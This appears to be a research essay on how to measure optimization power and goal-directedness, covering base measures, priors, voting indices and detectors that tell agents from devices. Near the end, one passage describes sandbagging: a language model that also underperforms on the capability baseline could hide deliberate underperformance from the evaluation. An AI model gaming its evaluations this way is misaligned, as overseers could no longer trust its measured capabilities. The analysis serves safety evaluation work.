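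Suppose a robot can leave a room's books sorted on the shelf, unsorted on the shelf, on the bed or on the floor, and it always leaves them unsorted on the shelf. If the target is whether the room is tidy, meaning the books are on the shelf, the best prediction splits its probability evenly between the two shelf arrangements, and the robot scores 1 bit. If the target is the exact arrangement, the robot scores 2 bits. Because the exact arrangement determines whether the room is tidy, the result about the lamp and the sleeper implies that merging target outcomes can lower the score but never raise it.

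Rajcic and Søgaard raise the same issue when they ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness describe how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the chosen reference frame, including where we draw the system's boundary. Both papers seem right that no score is independent of the model. But for a fixed set of variables and weights, it is still a fact about the mouse that a wish for cheese predicts its movements better than chance.

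The score also depends on the situations in which someone observes the system, as in the coin game. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first actions differ and they therefore spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing a system under changed conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate its true goals from accidental ones.

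### Policies from random rewards

MEG uses whichever candidate goal explains a policy best. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, average over goals. They consider two ways of picking a policy at random. One chooses every action uniformly. The other draws a random reward for each state or transition and then picks a policy that is optimal, or nearly optimal, for those rewards. A policy's score is

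G = (probability of getting it from random rewards) / (probability of getting it from random actions).

Suppose an agent can enter either a dead end or a room with two one-way exits, a and b. Only the dead end and the places beyond the two exits have rewards, which are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A policy specifies a choice at the start and a choice in the room, so there are four policies, each with probability ¼ under random actions. Entering the room and leaving by a is optimal if the place beyond a has the highest reward, which has probability ⅓, so G is 4/3. The policy that enters the dead end, but would leave by a if the agent were in the room, is optimal with probability ⅙, so G is 2/3.

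The table shows what happens if we change either sampling rule, assuming that the agent chooses at random between equally good buttons.

| Change | G for the room, then a | G for the dead end |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| dead end's reward is uniform between 0 and 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| three buttons lead to the dead end | 8/3 | 4/9 |
| three buttons lead to the room | 8/9 | 4/3 |

Making the dead end's reward larger on average exactly reverses the scores. Adding buttons for the room also gives the dead end the higher score, because random actions now lead to the room three times in four. MEG doesn't weight goals, so with the final place as the target, it gives the first policy 2 bits and the second 1 bit in both of the first two rows, though extra buttons would still change these values.

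Xu and Rivera estimate G by training a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two sources. If the classifier gives a policy a probability p of having come from random rewards, G is p/(1 − p). They tried this on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always stay where it was. The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed put, and policies that did so less often scored higher. In less structured environments, the optimal policies for random rewards were spread almost evenly over all policies, so the classifier had little to detect.

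Weighting the rewards differently changes what the classifier tests. Xu and Rivera also drew *sparse* rewards, which are close to zero in all but a few states, because pursuing them should require looking further ahead. They trained policies on the normal reward of a simple taxi game. These policies looked strongly goal-directed when the classifier compared uniform rewards with random actions, but the same kind of policy scored close to zero when it compared sparse rewards with uniform ones.

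Other tests on the taxi game suggest that the classifiers had learned something narrower than goal-directedness. Xu and Rivera altered trained policies so that the taxi moved in about half the states where it would have stayed put. The altered policies scored higher than the originals. When they changed 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the scores hardly changed. They concluded that the classifiers were probably responding to how often a policy stays in the same state, and called these tests inconclusive.

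They also fine-tuned LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on maths problems. One version learned from a single random token in each text and another from every token. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could still distinguish the two versions on a different set of problems, and it placed models that learned from ten tokens per text in between. This shows that sparse training has a detectable effect on activations, but a model that learned from fewer tokens need not be pursuing a goal.

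## Whether any base measure is privileged

Formal measures of agency put weights on very different things, but similar changes of description disturb most of them.

| Measure | What carries weight | Usual weighting | What changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization power | outcomes | equal, or a default distribution | splitting outcomes and resetting to equal weights |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | outcomes | a default distribution | splitting outcomes and resetting to equal weights |
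| Flint's optimizing systems | physical states | number or volume of states | merging states by ignoring molecules, which makes a large target small |
| Legg–Hutter intelligence | environments | halves with each extra bit of program | switching to another universal machine |
| Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence | policies | halves with each extra bit of program | switching to another universal machine |
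| Empowerment | actions | whichever weighting carries most information | splitting or merging readings that the actions influence |
| POWER and orbit counting | reward functions | a chosen distribution, or equal weight on every rearrangement | splitting a state into several that the agent can choose between |
| Gallow's random desires | the values of worlds | independent and alike | splitting one world into many variants |
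| MEG | actions | equal | splitting an action, or merging target outcomes |

Splitting a possibility into finer ones usually does no harm if their weights add up to the weight of the original. This rule keeps a chosen base measure consistent, but it doesn't help in choosing between base measures.

### Two small results

Knowing which outcome occurred and how an agent ranks the alternatives puts almost no limit on its optimization power. Let the target be the set of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and suppose it doesn't include every possible outcome. Then for any number b above zero, some base measure makes the agent's optimization power exactly b bits.

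To prove this, pick one outcome inside the target and one outside. Give the inside one a weight of 2^(−b), the outside one a weight of 1 − 2^(−b), and everything else zero. The target's total weight is then 2^(−b), so it scores b bits. To avoid zero weights when the target is finite, spread the first weight over all the outcomes inside it and the second over all those outside. In Armstrong's example with eight states, X6 scores 2 bits under equal weights, but 20 bits if X6 and X7 each have a weight of 2^(−21) and the other six states share the rest.

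All agents have to be scored with the same base measure, though, so no choice of weights makes two agents that want opposite outcomes both look powerful. If an agent scores 10 bits for getting a switch turned on, "on" has a weight of 1/1024. An agent that wants the switch off then scores only 0.0014 bits for getting it turned off.

The other result limits the damage when people disagree only moderately. Suppose two base measures μ and ν never differ by more than a factor of 2^c, so that for every set T of outcomes

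2^(−c) ν(T) ≤ μ(T) ≤ 2^c ν(T).

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of each part gives

−log₂ ν(T) − c ≤ −log₂ μ(T) ≤ −log₂ ν(T) + c,

so the optimization power of any result changes by at most c bits. A lead of more than 2c bits between two agents survives the switch from one measure to the other. The same bound of c bits holds for the KL divergence of a distribution from the base measure, which averages the logarithm of a ratio of this kind.

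In van Fraassen's cube factory, there is no finite limit on how much a score can change when the base measure is uniform over volume instead of side length. A cube with at most 1/1,024 of the maximum side scores 10 bits if side length is uniformly distributed and 30 if volume is, and the gap keeps growing as cubes get smaller. But if the factory only makes cubes with sides between 1 and 2 cm, the two densities differ by at most a factor of 7/3, so no score can change by more than 1.22 bits. To judge whether something scored a hundred bits, people need to agree only roughly on what is possible and how improbable its rarest parts could be, not on a single base measure.

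### Symmetry

In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed applying the principle of indifference to problems instead of events. Bertrand asked about a random chord of a circle but didn't specify the circle's size or position. If his question has a definite answer, that answer must therefore be the same for a slightly larger circle or one slightly to the left.

Jaynes turned this into a derivation with three steps:

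1. *Rotation.* The probabilities can depend only on the distance r between the chord's midpoint and the centre. On its own this leaves every answer open, as *The Principles of Probability* proved.
2. *Scale.* Chords that also cross a smaller circle with the same centre must follow the same law there. The midpoint then lies within r of the centre with probability (r/R)^q, where R is the radius and q is some positive number. This rules out choosing two endpoints uniformly on the circumference.
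3. *Translation.* Chords that also cross a shifted circle must follow the same law there too, which forces q to be 1.

A chord is longer than the triangle's side if its midpoint lies within R/2 of the centre, so the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a 5-inch circle on the floor. The lengths of the 128 chords they obtained fitted the prediction very closely. Jaynes's physical explanation is that straws following any other distribution would have to fall differently on neighbouring circles, and somebody who can barely hit the circle lacks the skill to make them do so.

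Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, showed that the same symmetries also produce Bertrand's other answers. Suppose we throw darts instead of straws, then lay a straw across each dart so that the dart marks the midpoint of a chord. Shifting the circle now changes the chord but not its midpoint, whereas with thrown straws it changes the midpoint but not the line. Translation invariance therefore requires the midpoints to be uniform over the circle's area, which gives 1/4. A third procedure spins a needle at the centre to choose a point on the circumference, then spins it again at that point to choose a direction, which gives 1/3. Drory concludes that the straw experiment doesn't independently confirm the symmetry argument, because Jaynes had the straws in mind when he defined translation. This seems right, since the argument is a good way to work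 out the consequences of a physical procedure but doesn't determine which procedure to use.

Jaynes also admitted that the method fails on some problems. A mixture of wine and water is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. The answer is 1/2 if the proportion of wine is uniform and 1/3 if the ratio of water to wine is uniform. Jaynes suggested that such a problem leaves so much unspecified that no distribution can respect all the symmetries at once.

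Orbit counting also relies on a symmetry, since it treats every rearrangement of rewards among states alike. Card players can treat all orders of a deck alike because shuffling removes their control over the order, but no comparable process shuffles an agent's rewards. The symmetry also depends on the list of states, which is why splitting the shutdown state changed the result.

### Maximum entropy

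Under the principle of maximum entropy, we choose the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit what we know. This works well for adding information to a base measure, but we must have the base measure first. Given a base measure m and a known average for some quantity u, the solution is proportional to m(x)e^(λu(x)), the exponential tilt that appears in Garrabrant's measure and in MEG. If we know only the list of possibilities, the solution is m.

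Suppose an outcome can score 0, 1 or 2, and we know only that the average is 1. Maximum entropy gives each score a probability of ⅓, so achieving a 2 counts as 1.58 bits of optimization power. If we record two ways of scoring 1 as separate cases, maximum entropy gives each of the four cases a probability of ¼, and the average is still 1. Achieving a 2 then counts as 2 bits, even though only the number of cases has changed.

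### Jeffreys and reference priors

A *Jeffreys prior* takes its weights from an experiment whose results depend on an unknown quantity θ. It is proportional to √i(θ), where the *Fisher information* i(θ) measures how sharply the probabilities of the results change with θ. It gives more weight to ranges of θ in which the experiment can distinguish more values. If we describe θ by another variable, the formula produces the pushforward of the old prior, so we get the same probabilities whether we describe a cube by its side or its volume.

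The Jeffreys prior doesn't solve the puzzle of the cube factory, because it depends on the experiment. If an inspector measures the cubes with a ruler whose typical error is the same for every length, the prior is uniform in side length, and a side of at most 1 cm counts as 1 bit. If the inspector weighs the cubes on scales whose typical error is the same for every weight, the prior is uniform in volume, and the same outcome counts as 3 bits. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) stresses that such priors come from the measuring apparatus and procedure, "not from thinking about the parameter". The prior also depends on the plan for collecting data. Someone who plans to toss a coin 20 times gets a different prior for its chance of heads from someone who plans to toss it until the third head.

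*Reference priors* extend the idea. In *The formal definition of reference priors*, Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009) choose the prior that maximizes the *missing information*, which is how much we would expect to learn about θ by repeating the experiment without limit. The result doesn't depend on the variable used for θ, and in well-behaved problems with one unknown it is the Jeffreys prior. But it is defined relative to a model of the experiment and a class of allowed priors, so it also depends on the instrument.

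Singling out one prior is harder when a problem has several unknowns. *Overall Objective Priors* (2015) considers the Jeffreys prior optimal in many respects for ordinary problems with one unknown, but does not recommend it for any known problem with several. Reference priors handle the unknowns one at a time, and according to *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, someone has to choose the order.

One of the failures is another case of splitting outcomes. For a list of results with unknown probabilities, the Jeffreys prior acts like half an extra observation of each result. Suppose we check a room 20 times without its tidying robot and always find it untidy. If the list contains only "tidy" and "untidy", we estimate the default probability of a tidy room as 0.5/21, so the robot scores 5.4 bits for tidying it. If we replace "untidy" with 99 kinds of mess, the estimate is 0.5/70 and the robot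 scores 7.1 bits.

*Learning Approximately Objective Priors* (2017) describes a reference prior as the distribution that maximizes the mutual information between the unknown quantity and the data. Empowerment comes from the same maximization, with actions replacing the unknown quantity and sensor readings replacing the data.

This maximization also selects a base measure on the readings, the one that minimizes the largest KL divergence from it to any action's results. For the grid agent in a corner, the selected measure gives each of the three reachable cells a weight of ⅓, and the divergence is 1.58 bits for every action. If the agent senses only its row, the measure gives two rows ½ each, and the divergence is 1 bit. So the method determines how to weight actions but not which sensor to use. It wouldn't work for optimization power, because the first of the two small results implies that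 no base measure gives the largest score.

### Dynamics, programs and forecasts

Physics supplies a base measure that nobody had to choose for this purpose, phase-space volume, which a closed system preserves by Liouville's theorem. Preservation is a real constraint, but many measures satisfy it. For example, a reversible world might have eight states, with six following one another in a loop and the other two alternating. Equal weights never change as this world runs, and neither do weights of 1/12 for each state in the long loop and 1/4 for each state in the short one. Ending up in a particular state of the short loop counts as 3 bits under the first weighting and 2 under the second. Real physical systems allow the same freedom. Because they conserve energy, multiplying phase-space volume by any positive function of energy gives another preserved measure. The dynamics also don't determine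 which variables to ignore.

Weighting by program length works for an infinite list and depends very little on how the items are labelled. Switching to a different universal machine changes a score by at most c bits, where c is set by the length of an interpreter, so the choice of machine matters much more for low scores than for high ones.

Unlike any of these conventions, a prediction of what would happen without the agent can be corrected by evidence. Suppose an untended room ends up tidy in 5 of 10,000 control runs. The robot's score is then 10.8 bits whether the Jeffreys prior covers two results or a hundred, so the choice of list, which clearly affected the score after 20 runs, now makes almost no difference. Experimenters still have to decide what counts as removing the robot and which circumstances may vary between runs. Evidence can also correct an estimate of the distribution of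 goals that a training process produces, but someone has to choose the training process. These two options seem the best candidates for a score meant to describe the world, but neither provides a single base measure for all agents.

### Voting power

Political scientists have tried to settle a similar choice with axioms. A *voting power index* measures the influence that a committee's rules give each member. Suppose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass.

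Three members hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a coalition needs 51 to win. A member's *Penrose–Banzhaf index* is the fraction of all possible coalitions of the other members, including the empty one, that the member would turn from losing to winning by joining. The largest member does this for three of the four coalitions, all but the empty one, so its index is 3/4. Each of the others does it only by joining the largest member alone, so their indices are 1/4. The *Shapley–Shubik index* is the fraction of all the orders in which the members could join where the member brings the total to at least 51. The largest member does this in four of the six orders and each of the others in one, so the indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Under both indices, the member with 49 votes has the same power as the member with 1.

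Counting coalitions gives equal weight to every coalition of the other members. Counting orders gives equal weight to every *size* of coalition, then divides that weight equally among the coalitions of that size. The same choice arises when assigning equal weight to either sequences of coin flips or numbers of heads, and the gap between the two voting measures can be as large as the gap there. Suppose 50 members with one vote each replace the two smaller members. A one-vote member is then decisive only when the largest member is the sole other supporter. The probability of this is 2^(−50) if coalitions have equal weight and 1/2,550 if orders do, or 50 bits compared with 11.3.

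The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices each follow from axioms. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, lists three properties of the coalition count: it doesn't change when members are renamed, it assigns no power to a member who never affects the outcome, and it satisfies a more technical "transfer" condition. *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited* derives both indices from axioms about collective decisions. Apart from conventions about scale, the two sets differ in only one axiom, so choosing between the weightings means choosing between axioms.

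This still helps, because an axiom can be easier to judge than a weighting. The order-based numbers above add up to 1, like shares of a prize. The coalition-based numbers add up to 5/4, which is possible because they are probabilities of being decisive, and several members can be decisive at once. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) draw a similar distinction in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, between indices of influence and indices of the spoils a member can expect from bargaining. Someone who knows which of these they want to measure has a reason to prefer one index. Napel compares the many available indices to road maps and geological maps of the same country, and considers most debates about which is better futile.

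An index of influence can also be wrong as a forecast. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (2002) points out that such indices look like definitions but depend on statistical models of voting. Weighting all coalitions equally amounts to assuming that everyone votes by tossing a fair coin. With a million voters, each side's share would then typically differ from half by only about 0.05 percentage points, and a single vote would decide about one election in 1,250. If the share typically differs from half by 5 percentage points instead, a single vote decides about one election in 125,000.

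Gelman and colleagues tested the coin-tossing model on elections in the United States and Europe. The model predicts that a voter's chance of being decisive falls in proportion to 1/√n as the number of voters n grows, but they found that it falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. This changes how many votes each district should get in a council if all citizens are to have equal voting power. Under the model, a district with four times the population should get only twice the votes, because each of its citizens is half as likely to be decisive within the district. Based on the election results, it should get about four times the votes.

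Napel notes that such indices also serve to compare the roles that rules assign to people before anyone knows what they will vote on. Equal weights used this way are a convention of fairness, so election results can't refute them. But someone who defends the weights as a convention can no longer call the result the probability that a citizen will decide an election.

### Is agency frame-dependent?

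Abel, Barreto and colleagues make a broader claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without a *reference frame*, a set of prior commitments whose choice is arbitrary. They start from four conditions that a system must meet to have agency, and argue that each depends on such a commitment:

- *It has a boundary.* A person who uses a stick to feel the way could be a system that includes the stick or one that excludes it. For a learning program, we could draw the boundary around the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and quantities such as the best policy can change as a result.
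- *It is the source of its actions.* A wrecking ball knocks down a wall, so falling over doesn't seem to be something the wall does. The method of Kenton and colleagues can make this judgment precise, but its verdict depends on which variables the causal model contains.
- *It has a goal.* A broken thermostat that always selects 20° fits the goal of selecting 20°, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. Ruling out such trivial goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
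- *It adapts.* A fixed rule that maps inputs to actions responds to its inputs, so it counts as adaptive if any change in output is enough. If only a change in the rule counts, it isn't adaptive.

The argument from boundaries is the least troubling. The person with the stick and the person without it are different systems, so we should expect them to have different properties. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and rest their case on all four conditions together. They also say that their argument is philosophical, with no formal definition of a frame and no proof. They leave open how to choose a frame, but mention Dennett's idea of choosing the description that predicts best as one possibility.

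Agency does seem to be relative to a frame, but calling the choice of frame "arbitrary" is too strong. Two frames can give different answers about whether a broken thermostat has a goal, but under either frame, a working thermostat responds when someone turns the dial to 18° and the broken one doesn't. The choice of frame can also serve a purpose. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* holds that optimization can only be measured relative to a stated set of configurations, events, probabilities and objectives. It then uses the probabilities to separate causes. To measure what AI systems contribute to a result, we can include the effects of human researchers in the base measure, so that only improvements beyond those effects count. Someone who wants to measure humans and machines together has a reason to leave those effects out.

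Speed is relative too, and few people consider a speed limit arbitrary. But the comparison is limited, because we can convert every velocity between two observers' frames once we know how fast one moves relative to the other. If a result scored 10 bits under one base measure, we can't infer anything about its score under another unless we also know how the two measures weight the target, or at least how far apart they can be.

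Some people want a measure that depends only on the system itself. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker compared optimization power to defining an atom by how much better we predict the world if we suppose it contains one. That definition might pick out atoms, but it would be a poor basis for an atomic theory. One reply was that optimization power is a measure, not a definition, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is. The commenter who had imagined the taco button answered that length is a property of the object but a default distribution isn't, and saw the same problem in thermodynamics. If entropy is only our uncertainty, then ice cubes seem to melt because we lose track of their molecules. A reader suggested using Kolmogorov complexity instead, since an ice cube has a shorter complete description than the same amount of liquid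 water whether or not anyone knows it. This measure doesn't depend on the observer's beliefs, but someone still has to choose the machine that reads the descriptions.

A base measure can meet part of the commenter's demand. In the commenter's example, picking up a water bottle from the table should take less optimization than making one out of matter in thermal equilibrium. Using a different default distribution for each starting situation gives this result. The distributions differ because only one situation starts with a bottle on the table, not because of anyone's beliefs. Someone still has to decide what else each default includes, such as a flatmate who might take the bottle first.

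## Detecting dangerous optimization

An observer who meets an unfamiliar AI system may not know what it is trying to do, or whether it is trying to do anything. A high optimization score means that the result was rare under the chosen base measure. To decide whether an optimizer produced it, the observer has to compare two hypotheses. By Bayes' rule,

odds of an optimizer afterwards = odds beforehand × P(result | optimizer) / P(result | no optimizer).

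Optimization power measures only the denominator of this fraction. The numerator depends on how strong optimizers are, so a 10-bit result is evidence against the presence of an optimizer if every optimizer would score at least 100 bits.

The reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* who raised this objection thought the score might still work as evidence if all strengths were equally probable. That is nearly right. Suppose an optimizer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 bits. On a continuous scale without ties, luck produces a score of s with density 2^(−s) ln 2, so the evidence for an optimizer, in bits, is

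log₂ [0.01 / (2^(−s) ln 2)] = s − 6.1.

A 40-bit result then gives 33.9 bits of evidence, and a 3-bit result still counts against an optimizer.

### The cost of an unknown goal

That calculation assumes that the observer knows the goal. If the observer doesn't, Yudkowsky's post recommends subtracting the evidence used to establish that a mind exists and to infer its goal and strength, and counting only the remainder as a net gain.

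Suppose a result scores 40 bits for a goal that takes 30 bits to specify, and about one system in 1,000 is an optimizer. A result this good happens by chance with probability 2^(−40). The probability that the system is an optimizer is about 2^(−10), and the probability that an optimizer has this particular goal is 2^(−30), so the probability of both is also about 2^(−40). Even if such an optimizer never fails, the odds are only about even. Allowing for its unknown strength, as above, lowers the probability of the optimizer explanation by another 6.1 bits and makes the odds nearly 70 to 1 against it.

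The 30-bit penalty is fair because there are about a billion goals of that length. Someone who searches all of them after seeing a result should expect to find one that was satisfied to about 30 bits by chance. The penalty doesn't apply if the observer names the goal beforehand, and the same 40-bit result then gives odds of about a billion to one in favour of an optimizer that never fails. The penalty also applies only once. If the odds are even and the system scores another 10 bits for the same goal in a new trial, the odds rise to about 1,000 to 1.

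### Errors in the default

All of this assumes the default distribution is correct. High scores depend on its far tail, where there is usually the least data.

Suppose an experimenter finds that each of 20 objects in an untended room is in its place half the time. Multiplying these chances gives a fully tidy room a default probability of 2^(−20), or 20 bits. But if a visitor tidies everything on one day in 100, the true default probability is about 1/100, or 6.6 bits. Checking the objects one at a time would hardly reveal the mistake, because the visitor raises each object's chance of being in place only from 50% to 50.5%.

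If one room in 1,000 has a robot that always tidies it, the experimenter who sees a tidy room will calculate odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favor of a robot being there, when the correct odds are 10 to 1 against.

If there is a probability ε that the default model is wrong in a way that makes the result nearly certain, the score can't be much more than log₂(1/ε). Someone who gives such an error a probability of 1 in 1,000 can't coherently report more than about 10 bits. Control runs can help justify a higher score, but each extra bit doubles the number needed. Supporting a 20-bit score with 95% confidence takes about 3 million runs without a single success.

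A default can also be wrong because it already includes the optimizer. Suppose the experimenter uses the past 1,000 days as the default, unaware that the robot was working on 200 of them. At least a fifth of the recorded days are then tidy, so the robot scores at most 2.3 bits. Demski's visitor, who already expects the friend to reach the airport, has the same problem. So does a developer who compares a new language model with its predecessor, as KL penalties do, because the comparison doesn't reveal an aim that both models pursue equally well.

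### Agents and devices

Pure chance is often a poor alternative to test the optimizer hypothesis against. A stone falls to the ground far more reliably than chance would predict, yet physics explains its path better than a goal of reaching the ground does. Orseau and colleagues therefore built a detector that compares agents with *devices*, which react to their inputs by a fixed rule.

The test uses a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's action depends only on what is in front of it and on its last move, which gives 24 situations. In each situation, the device has unknown probabilities of moving in the four directions, and all combinations of these probabilities are equally likely beforehand. The first move in any situation has a probability of ¼. If the device has made the same move all n times it has been in a situation, the probability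 that it makes that move again is (n + 1)/(n + 4).

An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons, each with a prior probability of ¼. At every step, it makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, where ε is unknown and uniform between 0 and 1. The detector starts with equal odds on "agent" and "device" and averages over the possibilities within each. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability under each hypothesis, so the hypothesis with the lower number explains the path better.

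| Path | Device | Agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 28 bits for a device |
| goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 9.9 bits for an agent |
| reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 16.6 bits for an agent |
| changes target partway, if agents can switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | 49 bits for an agent |
| the same path, if agents can't switch | 64.5 | 92.1 | 40 bits for a device |
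| moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 3.6 bits for a device |

Most of these verdicts match what a person would say. The detector still recognises an agent that takes nearly twice as many steps as necessary.

For the path that changes target, the result depends heavily on the priors. Orseau and colleagues let the agent switch goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), and the evidence for an agent is then overwhelming. Without that allowance, the path looks like a very bad attempt to reach any single balloon, so the evidence overwhelmingly favors a device instead.

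The result also depends on the prior probability that a system is an agent and on the prior over its goals. If agents and non-agents are equally likely at the start, the direct path to a balloon gives a 99.9% probability of an agent, but this falls to about 49% if only one system in 1,000 is an agent. Keeping the odds equal but spreading the prior evenly over 4,000 goals, only one of which explains the path, would have nearly the same effect.

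The random walk got a 92% probability of being a device, but neither the device hypothesis nor the agent hypothesis explains it well. A fair four-sided die would give the path a score of 138.6, better than both. If we add the die as a third hypothesis and weight all three equally, the die gets a probability of about 95%. A high probability of "device" can therefore just mean that the agent hypothesis fit the path worse.

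The list of goals limits the detector in a similar way. In another test, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the detector classed it as a device. Orseau and colleagues argue that a simple rule explains this behavior without intentions, though they acknowledge that it is tempting to say the triangle wants to avoid walls. They are probably right, but the list contained only balloons, so the detector couldn't have attributed the goal of avoiding walls to anything.

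Orseau and colleagues also consider replacing these small lists with all computable devices, weighted by program length. A device whose program contains a planner and a goal can then behave exactly like an agent. If the planner takes 300 bits, the evidence for an agent can never exceed about 300 bits, however long anyone watches. Penalizing devices for computing time weakens this limit but creates the opposite problem, because agents aren't penalized for planning and everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for each bit of the agent's goal, but they didn't test this.

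### A model's own capability as the reference

A weak system can pursue a goal wholeheartedly and still do badly. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues try to separate effort from ability by comparing a model with what it could achieve if it used all its skills:

score = (actual result − random result) / (result at full capability − random result).

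In one task, the model is given three, four or five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. To estimate its capability, the researchers ask it in a separate test to find the height of a single block. They then simulate a builder that judges every block as accurately as the model did in that test and stacks the two that seem tallest. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder averages 17 cm and the model averages 16.5 cm, the model scores 1.5/2 = 0.75.

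The second task is to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third version also requires the model to build the towers, while 20% of its actions go wrong and random Wikipedia excerpts sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines measuring, planning and building. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

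Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. They took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not take them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed far below its estimated capability. Models ranked roughly the same across tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable property.

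An online commentary on the study, *GDM paper*, reports scores above 95% for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 and above 70% for GPT-4. It calls the measure mostly saturated, meaning that there is little room left to show whether later models are more goal-directed. It also suggests that an unexpectedly low score could be a warning sign of *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on a test.

That would work only if the model does its best on the separate capability tests. If it also measures carelessly there, the predicted tower height might fall from 17 to 16.5 cm, and the model's score would rise from 0.75 to 1 even though its towers are no taller. The prediction would then already include the carelessness that the test is supposed to reveal.

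The study also measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with careful measuring. A low score could therefore come from a competing goal as easily as from a lack of goals, and a detector of hidden goals would need to distinguish these two cases.

### Looking inside the system

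Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that either behaviour or internal states can settle what a system's goal is. Most behavioural measures model one agent in an environment that varies at random. If two mice compete for cheese, one that walks away from it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other has to guess which. Working out what each mouse thinks the other is thinking quickly becomes impractical.

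Researchers tested the internal approach by training up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and giving the finished weights to a classifier. The classifier did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. They concluded that many different weights can serve the same goal. But one experiment with raw weights is weak evidence against all internal methods, and other researchers have had more success with activations, the values a network computes as it runs.

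*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines both approaches. It tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, where the model had to find its way around walls to a goal. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to the model's performance. These checks are useful because a preference for particular directions could otherwise be mistaken for a goal.

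The researchers then added a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. An observer who considered the goal square the model's only possible goal would have dismissed these moves as noise.

They also trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. It identified about 70% to 76% of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid. However, some of these moves would be optimal there by chance, since two of the four directions often lead towards the goal on open ground. Changing the activations at a single layer also didn't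 reliably change the model's moves, so it is unclear how much the model used the information the network extracted.

Failure is also weak evidence that a system lacks ability. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) gives the example of the best player at a poker table, who can lose because of bad cards but would probably have won with different ones.

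### Rare results and harmful results

Even a perfect detector of optimization would not necessarily detect danger. Sorting a shuffled deck of cards can count as 226 bits of optimization and is harmless, whereas in Yudkowsky's example, setting a switch to destroy the world takes only one bit.

Harm depends on which variables a system steers. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) describes goal-directed behaviour as a fall in the entropy of an open subsystem, as when a football that could be anywhere in the stadium ends up in the goal. An observer who watches only the crowd will not detect this fall in entropy.

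Suppose two robots tidy a room equally well, but one also unlocks the front door every night. The door would otherwise be unlocked one night in 1,000. An observer who records only whether the room is tidy gives both robots the same score. If the observer also records the door, the second robot's unlocking it counts as a 10-bit departure from the default.

It makes more sense to decide in advance which variables would matter most if someone steered them than to record everything. If an observer records 1,000 variables and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of taking an unusual value, about one will do so on average by chance alone. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* mentions a content recommender that may be influencing its users' preferences. A record of clicks alone could make it look like a good recommender, so the observer has to track the preferences too, even without knowing which way the system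 might push them.

Measures of ability are limited in a different way because they don't predict what an agent will do. For example, a rise in estimated empowerment after an agent logs in to a restricted site may show that the agent can now do more.

### Making a score usable

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice if researchers state their modelling assumptions prominently. For an optimization score, that means reporting the outcomes, their weights, and whether anyone chose the goal after seeing the result. Orseau and colleagues set a good example by publishing the likelihoods alongside the verdicts, so a reader who rejects their equal starting odds can substitute others.

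Trying several base measures shows whether a disagreement about them matters. The tidy room scores 20 bits under one default and 6.6 under another, which moves the odds from 1,000 to 1 in favour of a robot to 10 to 1 against. That result is too sensitive to the default to rely on alone. If the two scores had been 60 and 45 bits, the choice of default would hardly have mattered.

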